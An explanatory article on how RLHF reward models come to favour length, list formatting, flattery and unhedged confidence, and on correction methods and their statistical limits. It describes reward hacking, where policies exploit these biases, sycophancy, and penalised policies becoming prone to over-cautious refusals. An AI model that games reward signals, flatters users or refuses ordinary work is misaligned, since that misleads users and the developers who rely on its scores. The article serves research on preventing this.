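# Removing Biases from Reward Models: Single-Bias and Linear-Correlation Methods and Their Limits

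## How a reward model comes to favour length, format or flattery

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to predict how much people would like the response. AI developers use these scores to train language models on tasks that automated tests can't grade, such as giving clear explanations or sensible advice. Reward models often give higher scores to answers that are long, formatted as lists or flattering to the user, even when those answers are no better, and a language model trained on the scores learns to write such answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. Since 2023 they have proposed many ways to remove these biases from the scores.

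### The training pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. Developers first collect preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which one an annotator chose. Some datasets take the labels from forum upvotes or another language model instead.

Next they fit the reward model. They usually take an existing language model, add a final layer that outputs a single number, and train it under the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability that people prefer one response to another depend only on the difference between the two scores:

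P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The training loss for a pair is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). Suppose the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, σ(0.8) is about 0.69, and the loss is about 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.17, and if they were equal, it would be 0.69. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

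In the last step the developers train the policy, the language model they want to improve. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Training aims to maximise the average reward minus a penalty that holds the policy near its starting point. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model. The ideal policy gives each response its starting probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) use this solution in their analysis in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

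Four procedures recur in this literature:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates the policy in small, clipped steps, with a second network that estimates the reward to expect.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops that second network and compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves.
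- Best-of-N involves no training of the policy at all: it samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

### How length gets into the score

The Bradley-Terry loss does not distinguish features that improve a response from features that merely tend to accompany better responses. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The chosen response is the longer one in 66% of pairs in the paper's test set.

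If a reward model can count words but cannot judge content, and it scores every response the same, its loss on each of those pairs is 0.693. If it adds a bonus b to the longer response, which wins 66% of the time, the average loss becomes −0.66 log σ(b) − 0.34 log σ(−b). This reaches its minimum of 0.641 when σ(b) = 0.66, which coincidentally puts b at about 0.66 too. Training will therefore produce the bonus whether annotators valued the extra information in longer answers or were misled by padding. A model that can also judge content keeps only the part of the bonus that its content score does not already supply.

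The ordinary reward model that Chen and colleagues trained had learned to favour longer responses. It matched the annotators' choice on 86.8% of pairs where the chosen response was longer, but on only 39.3% of pairs where it was shorter, which is worse than chance. Its overall accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 66% for always picking the longer response.

Training a policy then magnifies the bonus. Under the formula for the ideal policy, with β at 0.1, a bonus of 0.66 multiplies the odds of a long response over an equally good short one by e^6.6, or more than 700. Real training runs stop short of the ideal but move the policy in the same direction, so a modest bias in the data can make the policy strongly favour long responses.

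### The study that made length the standard case

Earlier work had noticed that outputs grow longer during RLHF and mostly attributed this to PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's improvement came from longer outputs. They trained reward models and policies from Llama-7B on three datasets with quite different sources of preferences. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, Stack contains technical questions from StackExchange, and RLCD contains dialogues with two responses from a language model, one written under instructions to be helpful and the other to be unhelpful.

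| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of preferences | human annotators | upvotes | synthetic |
| Examples | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Accuracy of always picking the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
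| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The correlations are Pearson coefficients, which range from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Singhal and colleagues computed them among eight responses to the same prompt and then averaged across prompts, so the figures do not come from some prompts calling for longer answers.

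To split the reward gain, they sorted responses into buckets 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or a piece of one) and compared the reward before and after PPO within each bucket. Any gain that remains at equal length must come from something other than length. On WebGPT, only 0.02 of the total gain of 0.82 remained. That comparison is shaky because the lengths before and after PPO hardly overlapped. But in a second run, where three times the KL penalty kept outputs much shorter, still only 15% of the gain came from other features. Stack looks better partly because its outputs were already close to the length limit and could not grow much longer.

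They then discarded the learned reward and ran PPO with a reward that depended only on how close a response came to a target length. This did about as well, as the bottom rows of the table show. A further comparison is evidence against judge bias explaining the whole result. The judges were simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, which may themselves favour long answers. But picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48% and 52% of comparisons on WebGPT and RLCD, even though it gave longer outputs than length-only PPO. Length-only training evidently changed more than length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to add content to make responses longer.

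In a dataset where the longer answer won only 56% of the time, the reward model's scores still correlated with length at 0.72. On most pairs, the score difference stayed near zero throughout training, so the model learned little from them. Its confident judgements mostly favoured the longer answer, and so did most of its confident mistakes. The model seems to have learned a lot from a small set of easy pairs. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a length bias even though the chosen responses in the training data were shorter on average (623 tokens against 707, counting the prompt). The standard reward model's scores still correlated with length at 0.533 on a separate benchmark. A few very long rejected responses could have raised the rejected average enough to hide a tendency for chosen responses to be longer.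 Checking that chosen and rejected responses have similar mean lengths therefore doesn't rule out a length bias.

Singhal and colleagues tried several ways to fix the problem, but none worked on all three datasets. Changes to the PPO stage, including a stronger KL penalty and a deduction for length, kept outputs shorter than standard PPO usually did, but they always lowered the reward, and outputs still grew longer than the starting model's. With the length deduction, training made no progress on two of the datasets. Balancing the preference data by length removed the correlation with length on WebGPT but reduced the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation. On Stack it worked, and the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat standard PPO 57% of the time. In the first version of their paper, Singhal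 and colleagues also warn that the findings may not carry over to larger closed models with better preference data.

### Bias attributes

A bias attribute is a measurable feature of a response that the score should not reward for its own sake. The qualifier "for its own sake" is needed because the same feature can relate to quality in three ways.

A feature that a reward model favours may be unrelated to the quality of the answer. For example, putting a whole answer in bold type adds no information, so a higher score for the bold version is wrong.

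A longer answer often contains more information as well as more padding, so length may be partial evidence of quality. Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as spurious if the expected true reward does not change with it when the prompt and the response's other features stay fixed. Length may not meet this definition, they write, because it reflects several influences at once. Removing its effect entirely would then do harm. They cite experiments by Bu and colleagues in which two ways of cutting the link between score and length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer response.

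The user may also have asked for a particular length or format. When a prompt calls for an 800-word essay or a bulleted packing list, the length or bullets are part of the task. A correction that uses only the response cannot distinguish the requested essay from a padded one.

Four attributes recur often, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates three of them with answers to a question about the health benefits of exercise. For length, it compares a ten-word answer with one that describes similar benefits at four times the length. For format, it turns a sentence naming three benefits into a numbered list. For sycophancy, meaning undue agreement with or flattery of the user, the answer begins by congratulating the user on an insightful question.

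In a sample of the training data for several widely used reward models, annotators picked the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. Bharadwaj and colleagues also rewrote answers to exaggerate one of five features at a time: length, structure, flattery, jargon or vagueness. Across the five features, the exaggeration correlated at −0.12 with what people preferred and at +0.36 with what a reward model preferred. The gap was smallest for structure, which people also liked.

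With sycophancy, it can be hard to tell which of the three relations holds. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed the helpfulness part of a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. They found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people chose, but that people also favoured truthful responses.

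In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) re-examined whether people prefer agreeable responses, using a grader that first checks whether the user's claim is valid. The share of pairs where the chosen response was more agreeable exceeded the share where it was less agreeable by 10.6 points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (votes by the public on anonymous pairs of answers) and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. This gap was often largest where agreeing was right, though it reached 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena on invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Much of the agreement that people reward is therefore deserved, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that deserved agreement can still teach a model a general link between agreeing and being rewarded. Reward models come to favour length in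 the same way.

The fourth attribute is expressed confidence. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared unhedged answers with the same answers preceded by a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Across five reward models, including some of the highest-ranked, hedging the correct answer cut accuracy by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models scored the unhedged one higher. The paper also found length biases in all five, but not always in favour of longer answers. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, give verbose correct answers lower scores.

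### The criticism of earlier methods

Li and colleagues (December 2025, ICLR 2026) argue that earlier remedies either target one type of bias or treat bias as a linear correlation. They put *ODIN*, which trains a score to be uncorrelated with length, in the linear group, along with Bu and colleagues' work on length and Zhang and colleagues' work on format. All three penalise the Pearson coefficient. They consider Shen and colleagues' method, which gives length its own output, usable only for biases that a single number can express. Li and colleagues have a stake in this assessment because they propose a competing method, which penalises mutual information, a measure of dependence of any shape.

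The two criticisms are separate, because a method can correct one bias with a flexible curve or several biases with straight lines. If the linear assumption is the problem, a curved dependence on length or format should survive a linear correction, and policies should exploit it. If the problem is correcting only one bias, a correction for length should leave flattery or overconfidence in place, or make them worse. The following sections take the methods one family at a time. They compare the published results with the first prediction, and with the second where an experiment measured more than one bias.

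## What a correlation of zero does and does not rule out

Li and colleagues criticize linear methods because two quantities can have a Pearson coefficient of zero even when one completely determines the other. A reward model could therefore pass a test for linear length bias while its scores depend only on length. The small invented examples below show how this happens and which other measures would detect it.

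### Four measures of dependence

Take n responses with lengths x₁ to xₙ and scores y₁ to yₙ, and write x̄ and ȳ for the averages. The Pearson coefficient is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

A response adds a positive term to the numerator if its length and score are both above average or both below, and a negative term if one is above and the other below. The denominator scales the result to lie between −1 and 1. The slope of the best-fitting straight line is r times the spread of the scores divided by the spread of the lengths, so r = 0 means only that this line is flat.

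Spearman's rank correlation is the Pearson coefficient of the ranks: the shortest response gets length rank 1, the lowest-scoring gets score rank 1, and tied values share the average of their ranks. Kendall's rank correlation looks at every pair of responses. A pair is concordant if the longer response has the higher score and discordant if it has the lower one:

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

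Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations both equal 1 whenever the score keeps rising with length, even along a curve. They use only the order of the scores, as best-of-N does, and a few extreme values barely affect them. In *Statistical dependence*, Tjøstheim, Otneim and Støve (2018) simulated 500 points with a Pearson coefficient of −0.53. Adding three outliers changed it to −0.36, but changed Spearman's coefficient only from −0.52 to −0.49 and Kendall's from −0.37 to −0.35. This resistance to outliers is useful for response lengths, because a few answers may be many times longer than the rest.

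Mutual information compares how often each combination of length and score occurs with how often it would occur if the two were unrelated:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of x and y, and an integral replaces it for continuous quantities. If length and score are independent, p(x, y) equals p(x)p(y), so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero. Any kind of dependence makes the total positive. The total is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely.

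### A score that peaks at a middle length

Suppose a reward model prefers answers of about 300 tokens and marks down anything shorter or longer.

| Length | Score | Length − 300 | Score − 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | −200 | −2 | 400 |
| 200 | 4 | −100 | 1 | −100 |
| 300 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 400 | 4 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 500 | 1 | 200 | −2 | −400 |

The products add up to zero, so the Pearson coefficient is 0. Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations are also 0. Spearman's is 0 because the score ranks (1.5, 3.5, 5, 3.5 and 1.5) are as symmetrical as the scores. (A common shortcut formula, which *ODIN* gives in an appendix, assumes that there are no ties and would return 0.05 here.) Kendall's is 0 because there are four concordant pairs and four discordant pairs, with two ties.

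To find the mutual information, treat the five lengths as equally likely. Each combination in the table then has probability 0.2, as does each length, so the ratio inside the logarithm reduces to 1/p(score). Scores of 1 and 4 each have probability 0.4, and a score of 5 has probability 0.2:

I = 4 × 0.2 × log₂(1/0.4) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) = 1.52 bits

This is all the uncertainty there was about the score. Anyone who knows the length knows the score exactly.

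A policy that starts out writing 100-token answers can gain four points of reward by tripling their length. The Pearson coefficient between length and reward is 0.96 across the three shorter lengths and −0.96 across the three longer ones. The coefficient is zero only for this mix of lengths, and training a policy changes the mix. A coefficient of zero on the preference data therefore does not guarantee a coefficient of zero on the policy's own outputs.

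Random noise and a larger sample do not remove the problem. Tjøstheim and colleagues simulated 500 points where one quantity was the square of the other plus noise, and all three correlations were between −0.03 and 0. Chen and colleagues found that *ODIN*'s Pearson penalty also brought the rank correlations with length close to zero. This rules out a steady rise or fall in the score as length increases, but not a peak.

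### A bias that levels off

In the second example, a reward model adds one point to very short answers and two points to everything longer. A developer fits a straight line to this bias and subtracts it.

| Length | Bias | Bias − 0.006 × length |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.8 |

The average length is 125 and the average bias is 1.75. The products of the deviations add up to 75 and the squared length deviations to 12,500, so the slope is 75/12,500 = 0.006 per token. The Pearson coefficient was 0.77 before the correction and is exactly 0 afterwards.

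The corrected score still depends on length, and it now favours answers of 100 tokens. Going from 50 to 100 tokens still raises the score by 0.7 points. Going from 100 to 200 used to make no difference and now lowers it by 0.6. If the bias stays at 2 for longer answers, a 400-token answer scores −0.4, below the 50-token one. The line has overcorrected, replacing a bias towards long answers with a bias against them, though it did remove 60% of the variance that length had caused.

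Subtracting the best-fitting line always leaves a Pearson coefficient of zero on the data used for the fit, whatever the shape of the bias, so the coefficient cannot show whether the correction worked. Similarly, a low coefficient after training with a Pearson penalty shows that training met its target, but length may still affect the score in some other way. Developers need to check the result with a measure they did not train on.

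Mutual information is also an imperfect check. In this example, the correction raises it from 0.81 to 2 bits because each length now has a different score, even though the scores are less spread out. Without noise, mutual information measures how well the score identifies the length, so a gap of 0.001 points counts as much as a gap of 10. A plot of the average score at each length would better show a developer how much reward a policy could gain by changing its length.

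### Pooling responses to different prompts

A correlation also depends on which responses are used to compute it. A pooled correlation uses responses to all prompts together, while a within-prompt correlation uses only responses to the same prompt.

Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to short answers on factual questions and to long answers on requests for explanation. Answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens score 3, 2 and 1 on a factual question, and 1, 2 and 3 on a request for explanation. The correlation between length and score is −1 for the first prompt and +1 for the second, but 0 when the two are pooled. A policy trained on these scores will shorten its factual answers and lengthen its explanations. Users may want both changes, but neither can be detected from the pooled correlation.

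The average of the two within-prompt correlations is also 0. Singhal and colleagues report averages of this kind. Theirs were far from zero, but an average near zero could result from opposite slopes cancelling out. Checking the spread of the individual correlations would reveal this.

Pooling can also hide a bias that runs in the same direction on every prompt:

| | Lengths | Scores | Within-prompt correlation |
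|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 100, 200, 300 | 5, 8, 11 | +1 |
| Prompt B | 300, 400, 500 | 1, 4, 7 | +1 |

On both prompts, the score rises by three points for every extra 100 tokens. The pooled correlation is still 0 because the answers to prompt B are longer but score lower. If the reward model added 10 points to every answer to prompt B, all six responses would lie on one straight line and the pooled correlation would rise to 1.

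Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt makes no difference to training. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only score differences between responses to the same prompt, so the constant cancels out, as it does in the formula for the ideal policy. A reward model could therefore satisfy a penalty on the pooled correlation by moving the scores for whole prompts up or down, without changing its preference between any two responses to the same prompt. *ODIN*'s penalty has this weakness in principle, because it uses the correlation across a training batch, which mixes prompts. The pooled correlation can also be positive when a reward model ignores length among answers to the same prompt, for example if prompts that call for essays get both longer answers and higher scores.

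### Two features that matter only in combination

The next example involves two bias attributes instead of one. A reward model gives a point to answers that contain either bold text or a list, but not to answers with both or neither. All four kinds of answer are equally common.

| Bold text | List | Score |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 |
| yes | no | 1 |
| no | yes | 1 |
| yes | yes | 0 |

Answers with and without bold text both score 0.5 on average, so the correlation between bold text and the score is 0. The mutual information is also 0. Each combination of bold text and score has probability 1/4, as it would if the two were independent (1/2 × 1/2), so every logarithm in the formula is log₂ 1 = 0. The same is true of lists. But the two features together determine the score. Each row of the table has probability 1/4. If the score were independent of the pair of features, that probability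 would be 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The ratio is 2 in every row, so the mutual information is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

*Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, a 2012 paper on how several sources jointly carry information, treats this pattern as the standard example of information that sources provide only in combination. Any method that penalizes each bias separately will miss it. Separate Pearson penalties for bold text and lists would both be zero. A more general measure, such as mutual information, would also give zero for both if the method still considered one feature at a time.

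Researchers who study algorithmic discrimination have found the same problem. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) describe a classifier that accepts all black men and white women and rejects all black women and white men. It looks fair on race and on gender because it accepts half of each racial group and half of each gender. They found similar but less extreme violations when they applied standard methods to real data.

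*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025) states the general rule that predictions independent of a combination of attributes are also independent of each one, but predictions independent of each attribute separately may still depend on the combination. The paper tests this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. A penalty that covered only the difference between white and non-white defendants left gaps between men and women and among the non-white groups. Penalizing dependence on all the attributes jointly brought the average predictions close together for every combination of gender and ethnicity, but reduced accuracy somewhat. The penalty uses distance covariance, which measures whether people who are far apart in their attributes also tend to be far apart in their predictions. Like mutual information, it responds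 to dependence of any shape.

A linear penalty can also handle the example of bold text and lists if someone first defines a third feature, "exactly one of the two is present", which has a Pearson coefficient of 1 with the score. But someone must know which combinations to define, and ten yes/no features allow 1,024. Kearns and colleagues proved that searching for the worst-treated group is computationally hard in the worst case, though ordinary learning algorithms worked well enough for the search on a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes.

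The perfect cancellation in the table also depends on how often the features occur together and separately. If bold text and lists each appeared in 30% of answers, independently, the score would have a correlation of 0.37 with each. Checks on single features will therefore often detect part of a combined bias, but it will look like a separate effect of each feature.

### When a linear measure is enough

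For two kinds of data, a Pearson coefficient of zero does guarantee independence.

The first is jointly Gaussian data, in which the two quantities together follow a bell-shaped distribution. The Pearson coefficient then describes the dependence completely, as Tjøstheim and colleagues explain, and the mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − r²), which is zero only when r is zero. If each quantity is only bell-shaped on its own, zero correlation does not guarantee independence. Suppose a number is drawn from a standard bell curve and a coin toss decides whether to flip its sign. The original and the result both follow the bell curve and have zero correlation, but they are dependent because they always have the same absolute value. Response lengths cannot be negative and often include a few very large values, so the Gaussian case is at best an approximation for them.

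The other case is a pair of yes/no quantities, such as whether the first of two responses contains a list and whether the reward model prefers that response. Their covariance, which the Pearson coefficient rescales, equals P(both yes) − P(first quantity yes) × P(second quantity yes). If it is zero, the probability that both are "yes" is what independence predicts. The other three combinations must then match too, because each quantity's overall probability of "yes" is fixed, so the two quantities are independent. For such a pair, a penalty on mutual information would aim at the same condition as a penalty on the Pearson coefficient.

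Reward modeling often pairs a yes/no attribute with a continuous score. Zero correlation then guarantees only that the average score is the same with and without the attribute. Suppose plain answers score 4, 5 or 6 with equal probability, and flattering answers score 1, 5 or 9. Both average 5, so the correlation between flattery and score is 0, although their mutual information is 0.67 bits. If half of the answers are flattering, best-of-8 will choose a flattering one at least 77% of the time, because only flattering answers can get the highest score, 9. Under the formula for the ideal policy with β = 1, flattering answers become nearly 14 times as likely as plain ones. For a similar reason, Lee and colleagues require the whole distributions to match, not just the averages.

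### Estimates from small samples

The examples treat a few responses as the whole population. In practice, developers estimate dependence from samples, and small samples give noisy estimates. If two normally distributed quantities are independent, the Pearson coefficient from n responses is typically about 1/√(n − 1) away from zero. That is 0.38 for eight responses to one prompt and 0.09 for a batch of 128, the size that *ODIN* used. Averaging the within-prompt coefficient over a few hundred prompts reduces the error to about 0.02, but a training penalty acts on one batch at a time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that small batches make perfect decorrelation hard to achieve.

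Mutual information is harder to estimate than correlation. Suppose eight responses have eight different lengths and eight different scores. Counting combinations, as in the worked examples, gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits even if the scores are random, because each length appears with only one score. Researchers therefore group values into bins or fit a model of the relationship. Li and colleagues use bounds instead of the exact value, so their method reduces an estimate during training, and the quality of that estimate depends on a second network.

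Small batches can also bias the training gradient. An ordinary loss is an average over examples, so the gradients from random batches average out to the gradient on the full dataset. *f-FERM* (2023), a paper on training fair classifiers, points out that this fails for penalties built on f-divergences, which include the KL divergence used to define mutual information, and that the resulting error can stop training from converging. Batch gradients of the Pearson coefficient are also biased, because it is a ratio of sums.

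How much this matters depends on the method and the batch size. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) compared four fairness penalties on census data with batches of 1 to 64 people. With batches of one, three could not beat a naive baseline. The paper's own method, designed to converge on small batches, came close to its full-data result with batches of four.

### Dependence and cause

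Even a perfect measure of dependence would not show that length causes a higher score. If longer solutions to a maths problem contain more correct steps, a reward model that scores only the correct steps will still give longer solutions higher scores.

A causal effect can also exist without any measurable dependence. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points per token, but the longer answers in the data ramble, which lowers the rest of their score by 0.01 points per token. The two effects cancel, and every measure in this section, including mutual information, could be zero. A policy that learned to lengthen its answers without rambling would still gain one point for every 100 tokens it added.

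The direct way to find a causal effect is to change only one feature of a response and compare the scores, as Fein and colleagues did with hedging phrases. Length is harder to isolate because adding words to an answer nearly always changes its content too.

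## Subtracting a length term from the score

The methods in this section treat a reward model's score as a sum:

score = quality + b(length)

Here b is the bonus or deduction that the reward model gives for length alone. A developer who can estimate b can subtract it from the score and keep the part that reflects quality. The equation applies the same b to a given length on every prompt, so it cannot describe a reward model that favours short answers to factual questions and long answers to requests for explanation.

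The methods differ in the shape they allow b to take. A fixed penalty makes b a straight line, a product of experts learns it with a second neural network, and local regression fits it as a smooth curve.

### A fixed price per token

The simplest correction is

corrected score = score − α × length

where the developer chooses the constant α. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used this as a baseline in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, with α at 0.001 per character, a value they took from earlier work. An answer 600 characters longer than its rival then loses 0.6 points. If the two answers had equal scores before, the Bradley-Terry formula now gives the shorter one a 65% chance of winning.

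Whether 0.6 points is too much or too little depends on the reward model, because some models' scores are spread far more widely than others'. When Huang and colleagues used reward models to rank 184 language models, the deduction worsened one reward model's rankings and had no effect on another's. The right amount also depends on how much the responses differ in length. In RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs where one is known to be better, 60% of pairs differ by less than 600 characters. In AlpacaEval, which compares language models on 805 instructions, fewer than 40% do, so the same constant has more influence there. Across 33 reward models on RewardBench, the deduction lowered the average size of the rank correlation between score and length only from 0.29 to 0.21.

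Singhal and colleagues tied the price to the reward model's own scale. During PPO they used

corrected score = score + (1 − length/N) × σ

where N is a length they did not want outputs to exceed and σ is a moving average of the standard deviation of the scores. Each token costs σ/N, so a response of N tokens loses one standard deviation compared with an empty one. As mentioned earlier, training made no progress on two of their three datasets. On the third, RLCD, the average output fell from 94 tokens under standard PPO to 72, but the policy won only 44% of comparisons with the standard one. They also tried charging only for length beyond a threshold, and training failed in similar ways.

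A moving average of this kind tracks changes in the spread of the scores, but not in how the reward model responds to length. If the length bonus levels off, as in the earlier example, a penalty that fits while the policy writes short answers becomes a bias against length once its answers get longer. If the reward model instead favours length more strongly in long answers than in short ones, a constant tuned at the start will be too small later.

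Subtracting a length term changes the spread of the scores, even when the constant is right. Lamparth and colleagues point this out and note that halving the spread has the same effect on the ideal policy as doubling β, the weight on the KL penalty. A policy trained on corrected scores may therefore differ from one trained on the original scores partly because it stayed closer to its starting point. Accuracy on preference pairs does not measure this effect, because it depends only on which response scores higher.

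Lamparth and colleagues also describe a 2025 re-test by Miao and colleagues, who applied Singhal's penalty to three newer language models with a different reward model. Win rates judged by GPT-4 still declined late in training, and the policies became more prone to over-cautious refusals. Miao and colleagues gave examples of these refusals but did not check whether an unpenalised policy refused as often, so the penalty may not have caused them. In Lamparth and colleagues' own reinforcement-learning experiment, a length penalty made the policy overconfident.

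### The penalty in direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model to subtract a length penalty from. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) therefore put the penalty into the training objective and derived the resulting loss. Here, π is the policy being trained, π_ref is the starting model, and |y| is the length of response y in tokens.

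1. The policy should maximise the expected value of r − α|y|, minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Here r is the reward that explains the annotators' choices, including any taste for length.
2. The ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × e^((r − α|y|)/β).
3. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + α|y| + a constant that depends only on the prompt.
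4. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry loss removes the constant, because both responses share a prompt:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_chosen)/π_ref(y_chosen)] − β log[π(y_rejected)/π_ref(y_rejected)] + α(|y_chosen| − |y_rejected|) )

The last term is the only change from ordinary DPO. It accounts for part of the annotators' preference in advance, so the policy has less to learn from pairs where the longer response won. Despite its plus sign, the term does not reward the policy for longer responses, because it contains nothing that training can adjust.

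Suppose α = 0.01 and the two responses in a pair differ by 40 tokens. At the start of training the policy equals the starting model, so both logarithms are zero and only the length term remains. If the annotators chose the longer response, the term is 0.4 and the pair's weight in the gradient is σ(−0.4), or 0.40. If they chose the shorter one, the weight is 0.60. Ordinary DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.5 in either case.

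Park and colleagues tested this with Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues and on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen responses are only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 80 tokens against 76 for dialogue and 38 against 35 for summaries. Ordinary DPO still produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. The penalty kept lengths much closer to the starting model's. In the win-rate comparisons, Park and colleagues used penalty constants of 0.005 and 0.01 for dialogue but 0.2 and 0.5 for summaries, so the right constant varies greatly between tasks as well as between reward models.

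With β held fixed, the penalty slightly raised win rates on dialogue and slightly lowered them on summaries, as judged by GPT-4, but neither change was statistically significant. Raising β also shortens DPO's outputs. At equal length, the penalised policies had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries than policies shortened by a high β.

The penalty also changed the course of training. Ordinary DPO reached its best win rate on dialogue within the first tenth of an epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the starting model's. The penalised run improved steadily over two epochs and finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, at almost half the length and with less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly exploits length and then fails to learn subtler features of good answers.

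They also found evidence that a constant fitted to preference data may not suit a policy's own outputs. On the training data, the reward implied by DPO, β log(π/π_ref), had little or no correlation with length, or a negative correlation when the penalty was strong. But on the answers each policy generated, length explained 30–46% of the variance in the implied reward (a correlation of roughly 0.55 to 0.68), including for penalised policies.

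Part of that correlation arises because the implied reward is a sum over tokens. On a policy's own outputs, each token adds a positive amount on average, because the policy tends to pick tokens that it gives a higher probability than the starting model does. Longer answers therefore get more reward even if the policy is not specifically biased toward length. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how DPO computes the likelihood of a response so that extra length counts for less, rather than subtracting a length term. The paper reports better performance than existing methods with outputs 10–40% shorter.

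### A second model that absorbs the bias

A straight line cannot follow a bias that levels off or peaks. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, let a second neural network learn the unwanted term. They trained two reward models together: a main model with 7 billion parameters and a "bias-only" model with 560 million. During training, a product of experts combined the two. This technique multiplies the probabilities that several models assign and rescales the result. Under the Bradley-Terry model, multiplying two preference probabilities and rescaling them is the same as adding the score differences:

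P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(main difference + bias-only difference)

This method also writes the score as a sum. If the small model scores the chosen response one point higher than the rejected one, the main model's initial gradient on that pair has a weight of σ(−1), or 0.27, instead of 0.5. The main model therefore learns mostly from pairs that the small model gets wrong or scores about equally. After training, the developers discard the small model and use the main model's scores for PPO.

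Nothing in the loss mentions length. Shen and colleagues relied on three choices to steer the small model towards it:

- Small networks tend to learn simple patterns.
- A higher learning rate also favours coarse patterns. The description of the method recommends about three times the main model's rate, though the listed settings work out at 1.6 times.
- They added random noise to the small model's input, in the numerical vectors that represent each token. The noise blurs the meaning of a response but leaves the number of tokens intact.

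The main objection is that none of this guarantees the intended split. Adding 0.01 points per token to one model's score and subtracting the same amount from the other's leaves the sum, and therefore the loss, unchanged, so the preference data cannot determine which model should include the length term. The small model could also learn to judge content, and discarding it would then lose useful signal.

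The published accuracies suggest that the small bias-only model learned some content. In Shen and colleagues' tests with BLOOMZ models of four sizes, its accuracy was always within a percentage point of the main model's. At the largest size, the bias-only model scored 66.7% and the main model 67.5%. The tests used the same Anthropic dialogues as Park and colleagues, where chosen responses average only four tokens longer than rejected ones, so a model that just counted tokens would probably have done much worse than one that used the content. The main model still lost no accuracy compared with an ordinary reward model, which scored 66.9%.

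Shen and colleagues also tested the split by running PPO with the small, bias-only model as the reward. Outputs grew from 513 tokens to 684, about as long as under an ordinary reward model (689). A separate reward model based on GPT-J rated these outputs below the starting model's, but rated ordinary PPO's outputs above the starting model's. This further supports the split, because the bias-only model had evidently learned to favour length without much of what makes longer answers better.

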